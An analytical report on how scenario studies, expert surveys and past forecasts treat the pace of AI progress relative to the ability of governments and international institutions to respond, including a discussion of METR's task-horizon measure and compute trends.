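In this scenario, the technology itself slows institutions down, whereas most accounts of the pacing problem take their slowness as given and focus on how fast technology is outpacing them. If AI capability doubles every year and public distrust lengthens the lag from two years to three, capability grows eightfold instead of fourfold before a response takes effect, even though AI is advancing no faster.

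Christopher Byrd, one of the experts, expects tools for making fakes to spread faster than tools for detecting them, which would leave periods when nobody has a credible way to verify a recording. He thinks middle-income countries would suffer most, because rich economies will have the best verification and fewer transactions in the poorest ones depend on records.

In this world, mostly companies govern AI, and not very well. Social media platforms have vetting processes that critics consider insufficient. Byrd expects AI companies to build detection tools, but foreign governments may not want American companies deciding what is real. Will Carter notes that controls on malicious uses of technology are often strongest where citizens have the least protection from their own government. A state could shorten its governance lag through such controls and leave its people worse off.

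*Trust Fails* describes how AI could weaken governance, but it does not estimate how likely any of this is or how fast it would happen. It also provides no evidence that AI has already reduced trust.

### AI as a product of the balance of power

Causation runs in the opposite direction in *Global Block Formation?* (Jungbluth, Kastner and colleagues, 2026), which describes six possible world orders in 2035 and what each would mean for the European Union. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, developed the scenarios with the Fraunhofer Institute for Systems and Innovation Research.

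The project team began with morphological analysis, using a list of more than two dozen factors, including one for AI that covered dominance, regulation and cybersecurity. They abandoned this method because the factors overlapped too much. For example, varying relations between the United States and China while holding those between China and Russia fixed made little sense, and almost everything was tied to the global balance of power. The team instead used two axes, the number of power configurations in the world and how stable they are. Workshops with people from politics, business and universities produced five of the scenarios, and the team later added Authoritarian International.

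AI thus went from a candidate uncertainty to a detail in each scenario. The study contains little about rules written specifically for AI, so the last column below is inferred from who controls technology in each scenario.

| Scenario for 2035 | What happens to AI | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| World Order Made in China | China leads and exports AI surveillance | China, through other countries' dependence on its technology |
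| America Great Again | The United States leads and draws in Chinese talent | The United States, which imposes standards that suit it |
| Two-Men Show | Americans concentrate on generative AI and China on industrial uses | Each superpower in its own bloc, with export controls between them |
| Five-Body Problem | Innovation is slow, secretive and often inefficient | Five powers, each steering its own technology |
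| Authoritarian International | Automation makes up for a shortage of workers | National leaders and networks loyal to them |
| Beyond States | Development stagnates and existing AI becomes a tool of social control | A few powerful companies and other private groups |

Politics determines how AI progress differs between these worlds. It stagnates in Beyond States because nobody invests amid so much disorder. It is slow in the Five-Body Problem because five suspicious blocs barely share research. Both are plausible, but suspicious rivals could just as plausibly invest heavily in AI and speed it up. Jungbluth and colleagues partly reflect this possibility in Two-Men Show, where both powers invest heavily and wastefully to stay ahead. Readers who are sure that AI will advance quickly whatever governments do will find the slower worlds hard to believe.

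The Five-Body Problem also describes a capable international body that does nothing about AI. Each of the five powers has a veto on this "World Security Council", which limits nuclear weapons, regulates migration and intervenes to contain wars. But the blocs communicate little about research through official channels, so they spy on each other. Powers that can cooperate on a familiar danger may still fail to cooperate on a technology in which each hopes to get ahead.

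In every scenario, the study recommends that the EU make decisions faster, with more majority voting and more small coalitions of willing members. It considers comprehensive reform of the European treaties politically unrealistic. All six scenarios therefore assume that European decision-making is slow. Each includes an "optimal position" in which the EU has become more effective, but the study presents this as a goal and doesn't estimate the chance of reaching it.

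### A scare that produces a regulator

The Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, has published the most hopeful of these stories about AI governance. *Three worlds in 2035*, by Engelke, Lindsay and Saffo, is part of the Council's *Global Foresight 2025* (2025) and contains three accounts of the world written as if looking back from 2035. The accounts consider how trends in geopolitics, the economy, technology and other fields might interact, without using formal axes.

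In the first world, a doomsday cult uses AI and synthetic biology in 2029 to develop a deadlier and more contagious strain of smallpox. Intelligence services and INTERPOL stop the release at the last minute. The scare leads most governments, including those of the United States, China and Russia, to quickly fund a new body to deal with the combination of AI and biotechnology. The body is modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programs, and its members include technology companies and scientific organizations as well as states.

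The governance lag looks short only if it is measured from the plot. AI must have become able to help someone make such a virus before then, and that was the change that called for a response. Until governments responded, the world depended on the police. The story also leaves out what the new body can do to a member that refuses inspection, so it is unclear whether the response is ever enforced. The response covers only one use of AI, and nothing in the story suggests that the same governments agree on AI in warfare, employment or anything else.

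AI has no named role in the second world, where China becomes the leading power. But China places more of its people in technical standards bodies, such as the UN's International Telecommunication Union, and so gains influence over rules that technology companies everywhere follow. The third world is about climate change, and AI matters there mainly because it uses so much electricity. Technology companies make their models cleaner, but the number in use grows so quickly that energy demand still rises.

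The clearest example of the pacing problem in Engelke and colleagues concerns solar geoengineering rather than AI. In their climate scenario, governments and private groups are already experimenting with ways to reflect sunlight back into space. Scientists warn that the effects are poorly understood, and no global system of regulation exists. The scenario could have described a very similar situation with AI.

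The treatment of AI may be changing. For the next edition, *Global Foresight 2036*, the Atlantic Council's technology experts contributed a separate analysis of how AI could reshape the world.

### Thirty years ahead

The longest-range forecast is the British Ministry of Defence's *Global Strategic Trends: Out to 2055*, published in 2024. It organizes the next three decades around six drivers of change. One covers technological advances and connectivity, with AI as one of many technologies. Another covers inequality and pressure on governance.

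A long horizon suits defense planning, since a warship ordered today may still be at sea in the 2050s. It suits AI forecasting much less well, since even the British AI scenarios for 2030 needed replacing within three years. Thirty years ahead, forecasters can sensibly warn that technology will put institutions under pressure, but they can't say much about how far governance will lag behind AI.

### The studies compared

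| Study | Horizon | Speed of AI | Ability of institutions to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Council, 2012 | 2030 | Critical uncertainty, within new technology as a whole | Critical uncertainty |
| National Intelligence Council, 2021 | 2040 | Background trend, within technology as a whole | Premise of the scenarios: the shortfall is likely to grow |
| CSIS | 2035 | Absent from two scenarios; in the third AI drives events, at no stated speed | Result of American politics in one scenario and of lost trust in another |
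| Jungbluth and colleagues | 2035 | Result of the balance of power | Result of the balance of power; slow EU decisions are a premise |
| Engelke and colleagues | 2035 | Background trend; AI sets off a crisis in one scenario | Result of a crisis in one scenario and of China's rise in another |
| Ministry of Defence | 2055 | Part of a wider technology driver | Part of a wider governance driver |

Only the oldest study treats both AI and governance as open questions, and its concern was that technology would arrive late. None of the newer studies has two scenarios with the same politics but different rates of AI progress. The British AI scenarios include two futures with almost identical AI but opposite levels of international cooperation.

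There were sensible reasons not to organize the forecasts around AI. A study of world order needs axes that separate one world order from another, and the number of great powers does that better than the capability of AI models. A reader can keep only about two or three questions in mind. If AI affects everything, treating it as background may also seem natural.

Leaving AI there can still weaken a scenario's main argument. In *China Stalls*, CSIS gives great weight to a shrinking labor force, citing estimates that China will have as many dependents as working-age people by 2075. That would be a serious drag on growth, but a much smaller one if AI and robots did a large part of the work. Rush Doshi comes close to this objection in his comment on the scenario, arguing that a slowing China could still become more formidable in technology and military power.

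### When governance failure is a premise

Several of these studies assume weak institutions in at least some of their scenarios. Such studies can still be useful. For example, if trust in records collapses, trade becomes more expensive, and small companies suffer more than large ones because they can't afford to verify everything. A trade ministry can plan for a collapse, and check whether its existing policies would still work after one, without believing that it is likely.

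The ministry can't use the scenario to estimate how likely institutions are to fail, because *Trust Fails* takes that failure as a premise and would read the same if the chance were 5 percent or 60 percent. The scenario also doesn't show how far behind institutions will be, or whether AI is to blame. In most of the worlds described above, international bodies decline because great powers ignore them or use them for their own purposes, which would hurt AI governance even if AI stopped improving.

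Readers can check a study by asking whether it could have reached the opposite conclusion. The 2012 *Global Trends* could have, since the council treated adaptation as uncertain, but a scenario that begins with a collapse of trust could not. When a premise rests on an earlier review of evidence, as in the 2021 edition, a skeptical reader should judge that review directly, because the scenarios make the premise more vivid without adding support for it.

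Several teams foresee weak institutions, but their agreement also adds little support to the forecast, because they read one another's work. Jungbluth and colleagues compiled their factors from existing reports, including studies by the European Commission, UNICEF and the World Economic Forum. Their entry on the UN's declining ability to act cites the Commission and an academic article. Treating the Commission's report and theirs as two confirmations would therefore count some of the same evidence twice.

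The same caution applies to optimistic scenarios. Engelke and colleagues describe a world in which a near disaster leads to a new international body within a few years, but they chose that outcome, so it doesn't show that a real near disaster would have the same effect. Showing that would require looking at how governments have responded to past ones.

A planner can fix part of the problem by running each scenario at two speeds of AI progress. In Two-Men Show, peace depends on a deal between two aging leaders that their governments constantly have to renegotiate. Suppose the two sides need a year to agree on limits for military AI. If AI capability doubles every two years, the limits may still suit the systems in use when they sign. If it doubles every six months, the systems will be four times as capable by then as when talks began, and the negotiators may have to start again.

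## What experts expect by 2035, and how past AI forecasts fared

Scenarios rarely include probabilities, so a planner who wants to know how likely institutions are to fall behind AI has to ask people who will estimate it. Two American think tanks have recently put questions of this kind to several hundred foreign-policy experts, most of whom expect international institutions to be weak in the mid-2030s. How much weight that expectation deserves depends on experts' record, which is poor for predictions of how fast AI will advance. They have almost no record of predicting how fast governments will act.

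### The Council on Foreign Relations survey

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a think tank and membership organization, collected 362 responses between April 30 and June 16, 2026. Respondents first described the world of 2035 using two sliders, each running from 0 to 100. The first covered the number of actors able to build frontier AI, from two or three to dozens. The second covered international governance, from all major countries following common rules with enforcement mechanisms to each running its own competing framework.

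Few respondents expected common rules. Brandt and Segal report a mean of 32 and a median of 29 on a scale where 100 is fully coherent governance. More than 80 percent of respondents scored it below 50, and 52 percent scored it below 30. Respondents saw a reversed scale, with full fragmentation at 100, so the median respondent set the slider at about 71.

Forty-six percent of the experts expected that only a few actors would be able to build frontier AI, and 54 percent expected that many would. Only 10 percent chose a score between 40 and 60 on the survey's slider. In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal suggest that the two camps disagree about technology. One expects better AI to keep requiring more data and computing power, which few can afford, while the other expects breakthroughs that make frontier models small and cheap. The split matters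 for governance because officials can inspect three companies much more easily than dozens spread across the world. It is a little less stark than it sounds, because the ends of the slider were labeled "two or three" and "dozens," and someone who expected eight builders had to choose a point in between.

Neither slider measures how fast governments respond, and neither do the axes of the British scenarios. CFR came closest to measuring governance lag in a later question, where it asked how well domestic institutions such as regulators and courts will have kept pace with AI by 2035. Only 5 percent of respondents expected them to keep pace.

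The question behind that figure, as worded in CFR's questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, is about 2035. Brandt and Segal write in one place as if respondents had judged today's institutions, and compare the answer with a March 2026 poll in which 74 percent of Americans thought their government was doing too little to regulate AI. Respondents could also choose "neither lagging nor keeping pace," so it doesn't follow that 95 percent expected a lag. And because the question covered "different countries" together, someone who expected Singapore to keep up and the United States to fall behind had no good answer to choose.

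Respondents worried most about job losses, democratic backsliding and AI companies gaining control over their own regulators. Three-quarters expected groups outside government to gain leverage over states, and almost 70 percent thought AI labs and large technology firms would gain the most. If they are right, governance capacity could shrink even in countries that pass laws quickly.

### Would an accident bring governments together?

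CFR asked respondents how much each of seven events would change their estimates if it happened within three years. The table shows four of these events.

| Event | Effect on governance | Effect on who can build frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Binding international treaty | More than 70% expect more coherence | 43% expect fewer builders |
| Serious AI accident | More than 70% expect more coherence; 9% expect minimal effect | More than 60% expect fewer builders |
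| Conflict between the US and China | 53% expect more fragmentation | 53% expect fewer builders |
| Large protests against AI | 44% expect more coherence; 35% expect minimal effect | 54% expect minimal effect; the rest are evenly split |

The treaty result is nearly true by definition, since a binding treaty is a kind of coherent governance. The accident result is more interesting, but Brandt and Segal overstate it when they write in their summary that more than 70 percent of respondents consider a serious accident the most likely trigger for change. Respondents judged what an accident would do if one happened, and did not rank the events by likelihood. A person could believe that an accident would unite governments but that there probably won't be one.

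The Forecasting Research Institute has estimated the missing probability by surveying AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters," people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. If such an event happens, experts put the chance that it comes by 2031 at one in four, and by 2035 at one in two. Multiplying these medians gives roughly 16 percent by 2031 and 31 percent by 2035. CFR had in mind any serious accident or security incident with international repercussions, which is a lower bar and so presumably more likely to be met. Still, a government that waits for an accident to produce common rules may wait a long time.

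The largest group of CFR respondents expects that if a binding framework emerges by 2035, an agreement between the United States and China will have driven it.

### Who answered

Of the 362 respondents, 119, or about a third, stopped after the first two sections, which contained the sliders and the events. The question about domestic institutions was in the third section, so at most 243 people answered it, and the optimistic 5 percent was about a dozen people.

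CFR recruited respondents by emailing its individual and corporate members and the members of a network of foreign-policy institutes that it leads. Among those who gave their details, 84 percent were based in North America, 41 percent were 65 or older, and 1 percent were under 35. When asked to rate their familiarity with each subject on a five-point scale, 73 percent chose one of the top two scores for international relations, but only 39 percent did so for AI. Brandt and Segal reasonably sought experts' expectations rather than a representative sample, but this makes the results depend on which experts were on CFR's lists.

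The majority view on whether only a few builders will develop frontier AI depends on the respondents' ages. Among those aged 35 to 49, 61 percent expected only a few builders, compared with 53 percent of those aged 50 to 64 and 32 percent of those 65 and over. Without the oldest group, the majority view would have reversed, with about 57 percent of the remaining respondents in these age bands expecting only a few builders.

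The pessimism about common governance depends less on the respondents' ages. More than 80 percent shared it, so it would remain the majority view even if the mix of ages were fairly different. Geography is harder to correct for because only about seven respondents were based in East Asia, too few to show whether Chinese, Japanese or Korean experts see the future the same way.

### The Atlantic Council survey

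The Atlantic Council ran a broader survey for its *Global Foresight 2036* from November 14 to December 5, 2025. The 447 respondents were strategists and foresight specialists from 72 countries. About half were American, and roughly three-quarters were over 50.

According to the Atlantic Council, 58 percent of the experts surveyed thought the world would have artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2036, which it defined as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities across any task. The experts surveyed were very pessimistic about the main international bodies.

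| Body | Less influential by 2036 | More influential by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| United Nations | 71% | 6% |
| World Trade Organization | 65% | 11% |
| UN Security Council | 58% | 9% |
| World Bank | 50% | 14% |
| International Monetary Fund | 41% | 14% |

If the same people answered both questions, at least 29 percent of them expect both AGI and a weaker United Nations, because the two shares, 58 and 71 percent, add up to 129 percent. AI would be most likely to outrun international governance if both happened. Yet 56 percent of respondents thought AI would have a positive effect on global affairs over the decade, and 32 percent did not. Evidently, many of them don't think a good outcome depends on strong international bodies.

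A weaker UN would not necessarily weaken AI governance, because governments could still cooperate on AI through smaller groups. When asked where international cooperation would grow most, 20 percent of respondents chose technology governance, slightly more than the 19 percent who chose climate change.

The survey's results on nuclear weapons are a reason to be careful with all these numbers, because answers about the next decade seem to depend heavily on events of the past few months. The share of respondents who expected no use of nuclear weapons over the following ten years rose from 52 percent in the previous year's survey to 78 percent in this one. The two ten-year periods overlap by nine years, so the passage of time explains very little of the change. Amy Woolf, a nuclear weapons specialist, suggests that people may have become less worried about Russia using such weapons in Ukraine.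 A different mix of respondents could also have contributed.

Specialists may also disagree with the majority view. Most respondents expected China to have the world's top economy by 2036, but Josh Lipsky and Jessie Yin, who work on economics at the Atlantic Council, called this very likely wrong because at 2025 growth rates China would not overtake the United States until 2041.

The two surveys agree about weak international institutions, but they are not quite independent, because both samples are mostly older Americans who follow foreign policy.

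### How AI forecasts fared

The best evidence on whether to trust such people about AI is how past forecasts turned out. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own. He found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most, while AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

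Two other sources show the same tendency over different periods. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists predicted the longest software task that AI would complete 80 percent of the time, a stricter version of the task horizon. AI had nearly passed their year-end forecast by the time the survey closed. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, also from the Institute, revisits predictions that 169 experts and superforecasters made in 2022.

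| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard math problems | Todd, August 2025: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd, August 2025: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest software task done 80% of the time | Panel experts, spring 2026: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 8, 2026 |
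| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open math problem | More than 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Superforecasters, 2022: 2.3% chance of the actual result | July 2025 |

Todd expected faster progress than most of the panel, but his two forecasts of test scores were still well below the results. He blames two mistakes. In early 2025, he couldn't tell whether a recent acceleration would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how test scores rise. A model that goes from 2 to 4 percent doubles its score, and a later improvement of the same size may take it from 10 to 20 percent, not from 10 to 12.

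In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes on four AI measures an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts in the field gave them 24.6 percent. General pessimism about technology doesn't fully explain these low probabilities, because the same forecasters greatly overestimated how much the price of green hydrogen would fall and how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air.

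Some longer-range forecasts have also done poorly. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated when AGI would arrive by comparing the growth of computing power with the amount a human-level system might need. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* says she got most of the premises right, including the importance of computing power, but that her central date in the 2050s was about 20 years too late.

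### Evidence on the other side

Todd chose which forecasts to discuss and judged his own. The misses in the table are also related, because a model that improves at math usually improves at programming too, and companies earn more from better models. Six wrong forecasts therefore provide much less evidence than six unrelated ones would.

Forecasters did considerably better over a single year, with modest errors that were mostly underestimates. In *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, by the research group Epoch AI, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent and the result was 40.7. The median for a test of simple computer use was 60 percent. Epoch AI called that fairly close when the best score stood at 66.3, but later corrected the score to 72.6. On a cybersecurity test, forecasters were 20 points too low.

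The boldest forecasts have tended to predict faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario published in 2025, depicted AI taking over its own development and reaching superintelligence within about three years. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by Lifland and Kokotajlo, two of the scenario's writers, found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted speed. They later raised this estimate to about 75 percent. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) rates four of five settled predictions as misses, including one that AI would make radiologists obsolete. The site picks the most prominent public claims, so its tally is weak evidence about ordinary forecasters.

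Forecasters also did well on the wider economy. Most expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one. They have mainly underestimated what AI can do and what customers will pay for it.

The panel's median expert gives AGI an 80 percent chance of arriving before 2100. If it does arrive by then, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Under the panel's demanding definition, AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor, and most panelists must agree that it has done so. Assuming AGI arrives this century, experts give it a 25 percent chance of coming before 2039. Without that assumption, the chance is about 20 percent.

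The Atlantic Council's figure of 58 percent by 2036 looks far more aggressive, but it is the share of respondents who expect AGI by then, not a probability. Someone who gave AGI a 51 percent chance and someone certain of it would both have answered yes. Even so, the foreign-policy respondents appear to expect faster AI progress than the technical panel does. The recent record leans toward the faster view but can't settle the matter. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no relationship between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their views of long-term risks. The research behind the superforecasters' reputation, described in the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, found that they could judge events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away, but forecasting ten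 years ahead is a different kind of task.

### If experts underestimate AI

Suppose a ministry needs three years to respond to a new development. It expects AI capability to double every 12 months, but the true doubling time is eight months. When its response takes effect, AI systems will be about 23 times as capable as they were at the start, rather than the eight times it expected. The abilities it expects at the end of 2035 will arrive at the end of 2032, so a program designed to be ready in 2034 would be late.

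The 5 percent of CFR respondents who expect domestic institutions to keep pace would then look too optimistic, unless faster AI progress also made governments act faster, which it might. In written comments, members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel agreed that faster progress leaves less time for policy to adapt, but some expected smaller disasters to push governments into adopting protective rules before a much larger one occurred. CFR's respondents expected an accident to have a similar effect.

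How much a department should adjust depends on whether it responds to new AI abilities or to the spread of AI use. A cybersecurity agency must respond soon after new abilities appear, and these have arrived sooner than forecasters expected. A labor ministry responds to the spread of AI use, and there is weaker evidence that forecasts of it have been wrong. Forecasters expected AI to assist with 4 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7 percent.

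### Why nobody has scored forecasts of governance

There seems to be no comparable scorecard for predictions about AI governance. One obstacle is that these predictions can be too vague to score. Forecasting researchers use a "clairvoyance test," under which a question is clear enough if someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it meant. "What will the top score on FrontierMath be in December 2026?" passes this test, but "Will institutions have kept pace with AI?" does not, because two people who knew everything about 2035 could still disagree on the answer. A question on the forecasting website Metaculus, about whether the policy response would be insufficient if AI killed more than a million people, has the same defect.

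Governments may also act in ways that a precisely worded question does not cover. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, 2026, two days after the survey closed, the American government ordered the suspension of foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This forceful intervention did not count because the models had already been released.

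Major acts of governance are also rare, so a forecaster can build a good record by always predicting that nothing will happen. In Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024), the first deadline passed at the start of 2025 without a treaty. Predicting that correctly took little skill, because the question had opened less than ten months earlier. Forecasters put the chance of a treaty at 19 percent by 2030 and 30 percent by 2035, while Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* shows 16 and 25 percent from just 22 people. Nobody can yet tell whether these forecasts are accurate. By contrast, AI companies release models every few months, and forecasters can check dozens of predictions against each release.

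CFR's questions about accidents and treaties are even harder to score because they are conditional. If no serious accident happens by 2029, nobody will learn whether one would have led governments to cooperate. AI now equals or beats the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional questions among the remaining challenges.

In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored predictions made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Participants had estimated, for example, the chance that each country on a list would declare itself a nuclear power and back the claim with a verifiable test explosion. The outcomes, known by 2022, showed that specialists had beaten generalists on the spread of nuclear weapons but not on changes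 to national borders. Accuracy fell faster with time on border changes, where expertise had given no early advantage.

The samples were small, and Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose subjects that change slowly, to give forecasters a fair chance. Their results therefore can't show whether specialists in AI governance would forecast better than informed outsiders, but the same approach could be used to find out. One suitable question, from CFR, is whether a treaty with binding obligations on frontier AI, and with verification that goes beyond voluntary reporting, will be in force by 2035. Forecasters would need to answer in percentages instead of on CFR's verbal scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely." Smaller questions would give results sooner, such as whether the EU's main requirements for high-risk AI will apply from December 2, 2027, or be postponed again.

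## How fast AI is advancing and what sets the pace

How fast AI is advancing depends on the measure. Test scores, prices, numbers of users and economic effects have moved at different rates since 2024, and each leaves out something a government would want to know.

### Scores, prices, users and effects

Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It estimates that the best models have gained about 14 points a year since late 2024. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports a gain of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the index. High scores don't guarantee useful work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do. None met the standard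 for an employee, including the two with the highest index scores.

The price of using AI has fallen faster than test scores have risen. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, cites two estimates of how quickly the price of reaching a fixed test score has fallen since 2023, one of 5 to 10 times a year and the other of 13 times a year. At the faster rate, a job that costs $10,000 today would cost about $770 in a year and $60 in two. These estimates apply only to what AI can already do. People who want the newest abilities are spending more. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher's daily use of AI agents rose from just over $600 in mid-August 2026 to $2,400 in October.

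Use has also grown quickly. The Government Office for Science puts ChatGPT's weekly users at roughly 200 million in mid-2024 and 800 million by late 2025. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025, and at a yearly rate of 8 times in early 2026. But user counts don't distinguish someone who asks for a recipe once a week from a programmer who runs agents all day, and revenue measures only what customers paid.

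AI's effects on the world matter most to governments and are the hardest to measure. AI has not yet had a large effect on national output or employment. Single projects can be striking. For example, AI helped translate a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. But nobody can combine such cases into a yearly rate.

### How METR measures the task horizon

The task horizon is popular partly because it comes in hours, which are easier to picture than index points. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, developed it and calls it the "time horizon." METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists to attempt a set of tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI system then attempts each task six times. METR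 fits a curve to the results, which in simplified form is

*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *P* is the system's chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the task horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

The horizon describes how hard a task is for people, not how long a system can run unattended, and AI agents usually finish several times faster than a person would. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a model with a two-hour horizon doesn't have an even chance at every two-hour task. When METR tested GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

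METR is running out of tasks hard enough to test the best models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the set to 228 tasks, but only 31 of them take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. In May 2026 METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a time horizon of about 16 hours, and warned that measurements above that length are unreliable.

The doubling time depends heavily on the period.

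| Period | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 196 days, using original estimates for the oldest models |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

### Three months or seven?

The Government Office for Science reports that the task horizon rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase, or about 7.5 doublings in 23 months, so the horizon doubled about every three months. The same report cites a doubling time of seven months, but at that rate the horizon would have reached only about 39 minutes by February 2026.

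Both figures trace to METR, and they differ mainly in their starting date. The seven-month doubling time is the average for 2019 to 2025, while three months matches the trend since 2024. GPT-4 already had a horizon of about 4 minutes when it came out in March 2023, and the best result barely rose over the next year. A calculation that starts in March 2024 leaves out that year, whereas one that starts with GPT-4 includes it and gives a doubling time of 4.7 months.

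Measurement error explains much less of the gap. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR's confidence interval for the 12-hour result runs from 5 to 66 hours. Using 5 hours gives a doubling time of 3.7 months and using 66 gives 2.3, both far from seven. METR's new set of tasks also made the trend steeper, because it lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised GPT-5's by 55 percent. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction that cut recent horizons by up to 20 percent, which is only a third of one doubling.

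Some doublings may also be easier than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's data and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The British calculation starts at 4 minutes, so it includes much of this easier range, which could have made the recent pace look faster than it was. But the pace stayed fast beyond that range. OpenAI's o1 had already reached 40 minutes in December 2024, and going from there to 12 hours took 14 months, or about 3.4 months per doubling.

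If a government's response takes three years to take effect, the horizon would grow 35-fold in that time with a doubling time of seven months, and about 4,000-fold with one of three months. A doubling time of four and a half months, which gives 256-fold growth, is a reasonable middle assumption because it covers both the standstill of 2023 and the rapid growth since. The range is so wide that planners should also test their plans at three and seven months.

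### Tidy tasks and real work

METR's tasks have clear instructions, and a computer can score the results. They resemble work a new contractor could do without knowing the project. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that the horizon covers only software work and that 50 percent success is a low bar. The success rate needed depends on the use. A hacker can try again after a failure and a programmer can check the code, but a hospital can't accept a system that fails half the time.

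The tasks AI can complete are far shorter when measured on real work and at higher reliability. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used data from inside two companies to estimate the length of research task that AI completes 80 percent of the time. His estimates were about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after he adjusted OpenAI's figure upward for ambiguous or impossible requests. Estimates extrapolated from METR's tests were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. He also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than those extrapolations implied.

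OpenAI's data look better at lower reliability. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports that agents' success on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. Agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March. At that lower level of success, the length of task they could handle more than doubled in seven months, so agents' performance on real work may be improving at least as fast as METR's long-run trend, though from a much lower starting point. Some of the gain could come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over.

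*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models do worse where success takes judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers improve models through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best when a computer can check the answer, as in coding and math.

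### Computing power, data and algorithms

Genewein and colleagues break progress down into three trends. Better hardware has increased the computing power a dollar buys about 1.5-fold each year, and companies have increased their spending on computing power about 2.5-fold each year. Better algorithms have cut the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance to about a third of the previous year's level. Together, these trends increase "effective compute" about 11-fold each year, which Genewein and colleagues round down to 10.

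Training data for frontier models has also grown, by a factor of 2.6 a year since 2010, according to *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, an OECD paper by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026). The paper also describes "scaling laws," the observed tendency of models to improve predictably as developers add data, computing power and parameters (the numbers in which a model stores what it has learned). These laws summarize past results and don't guarantee future ones. Ten times the effective compute might bring a tenfold gain in ability or only another small improvement.

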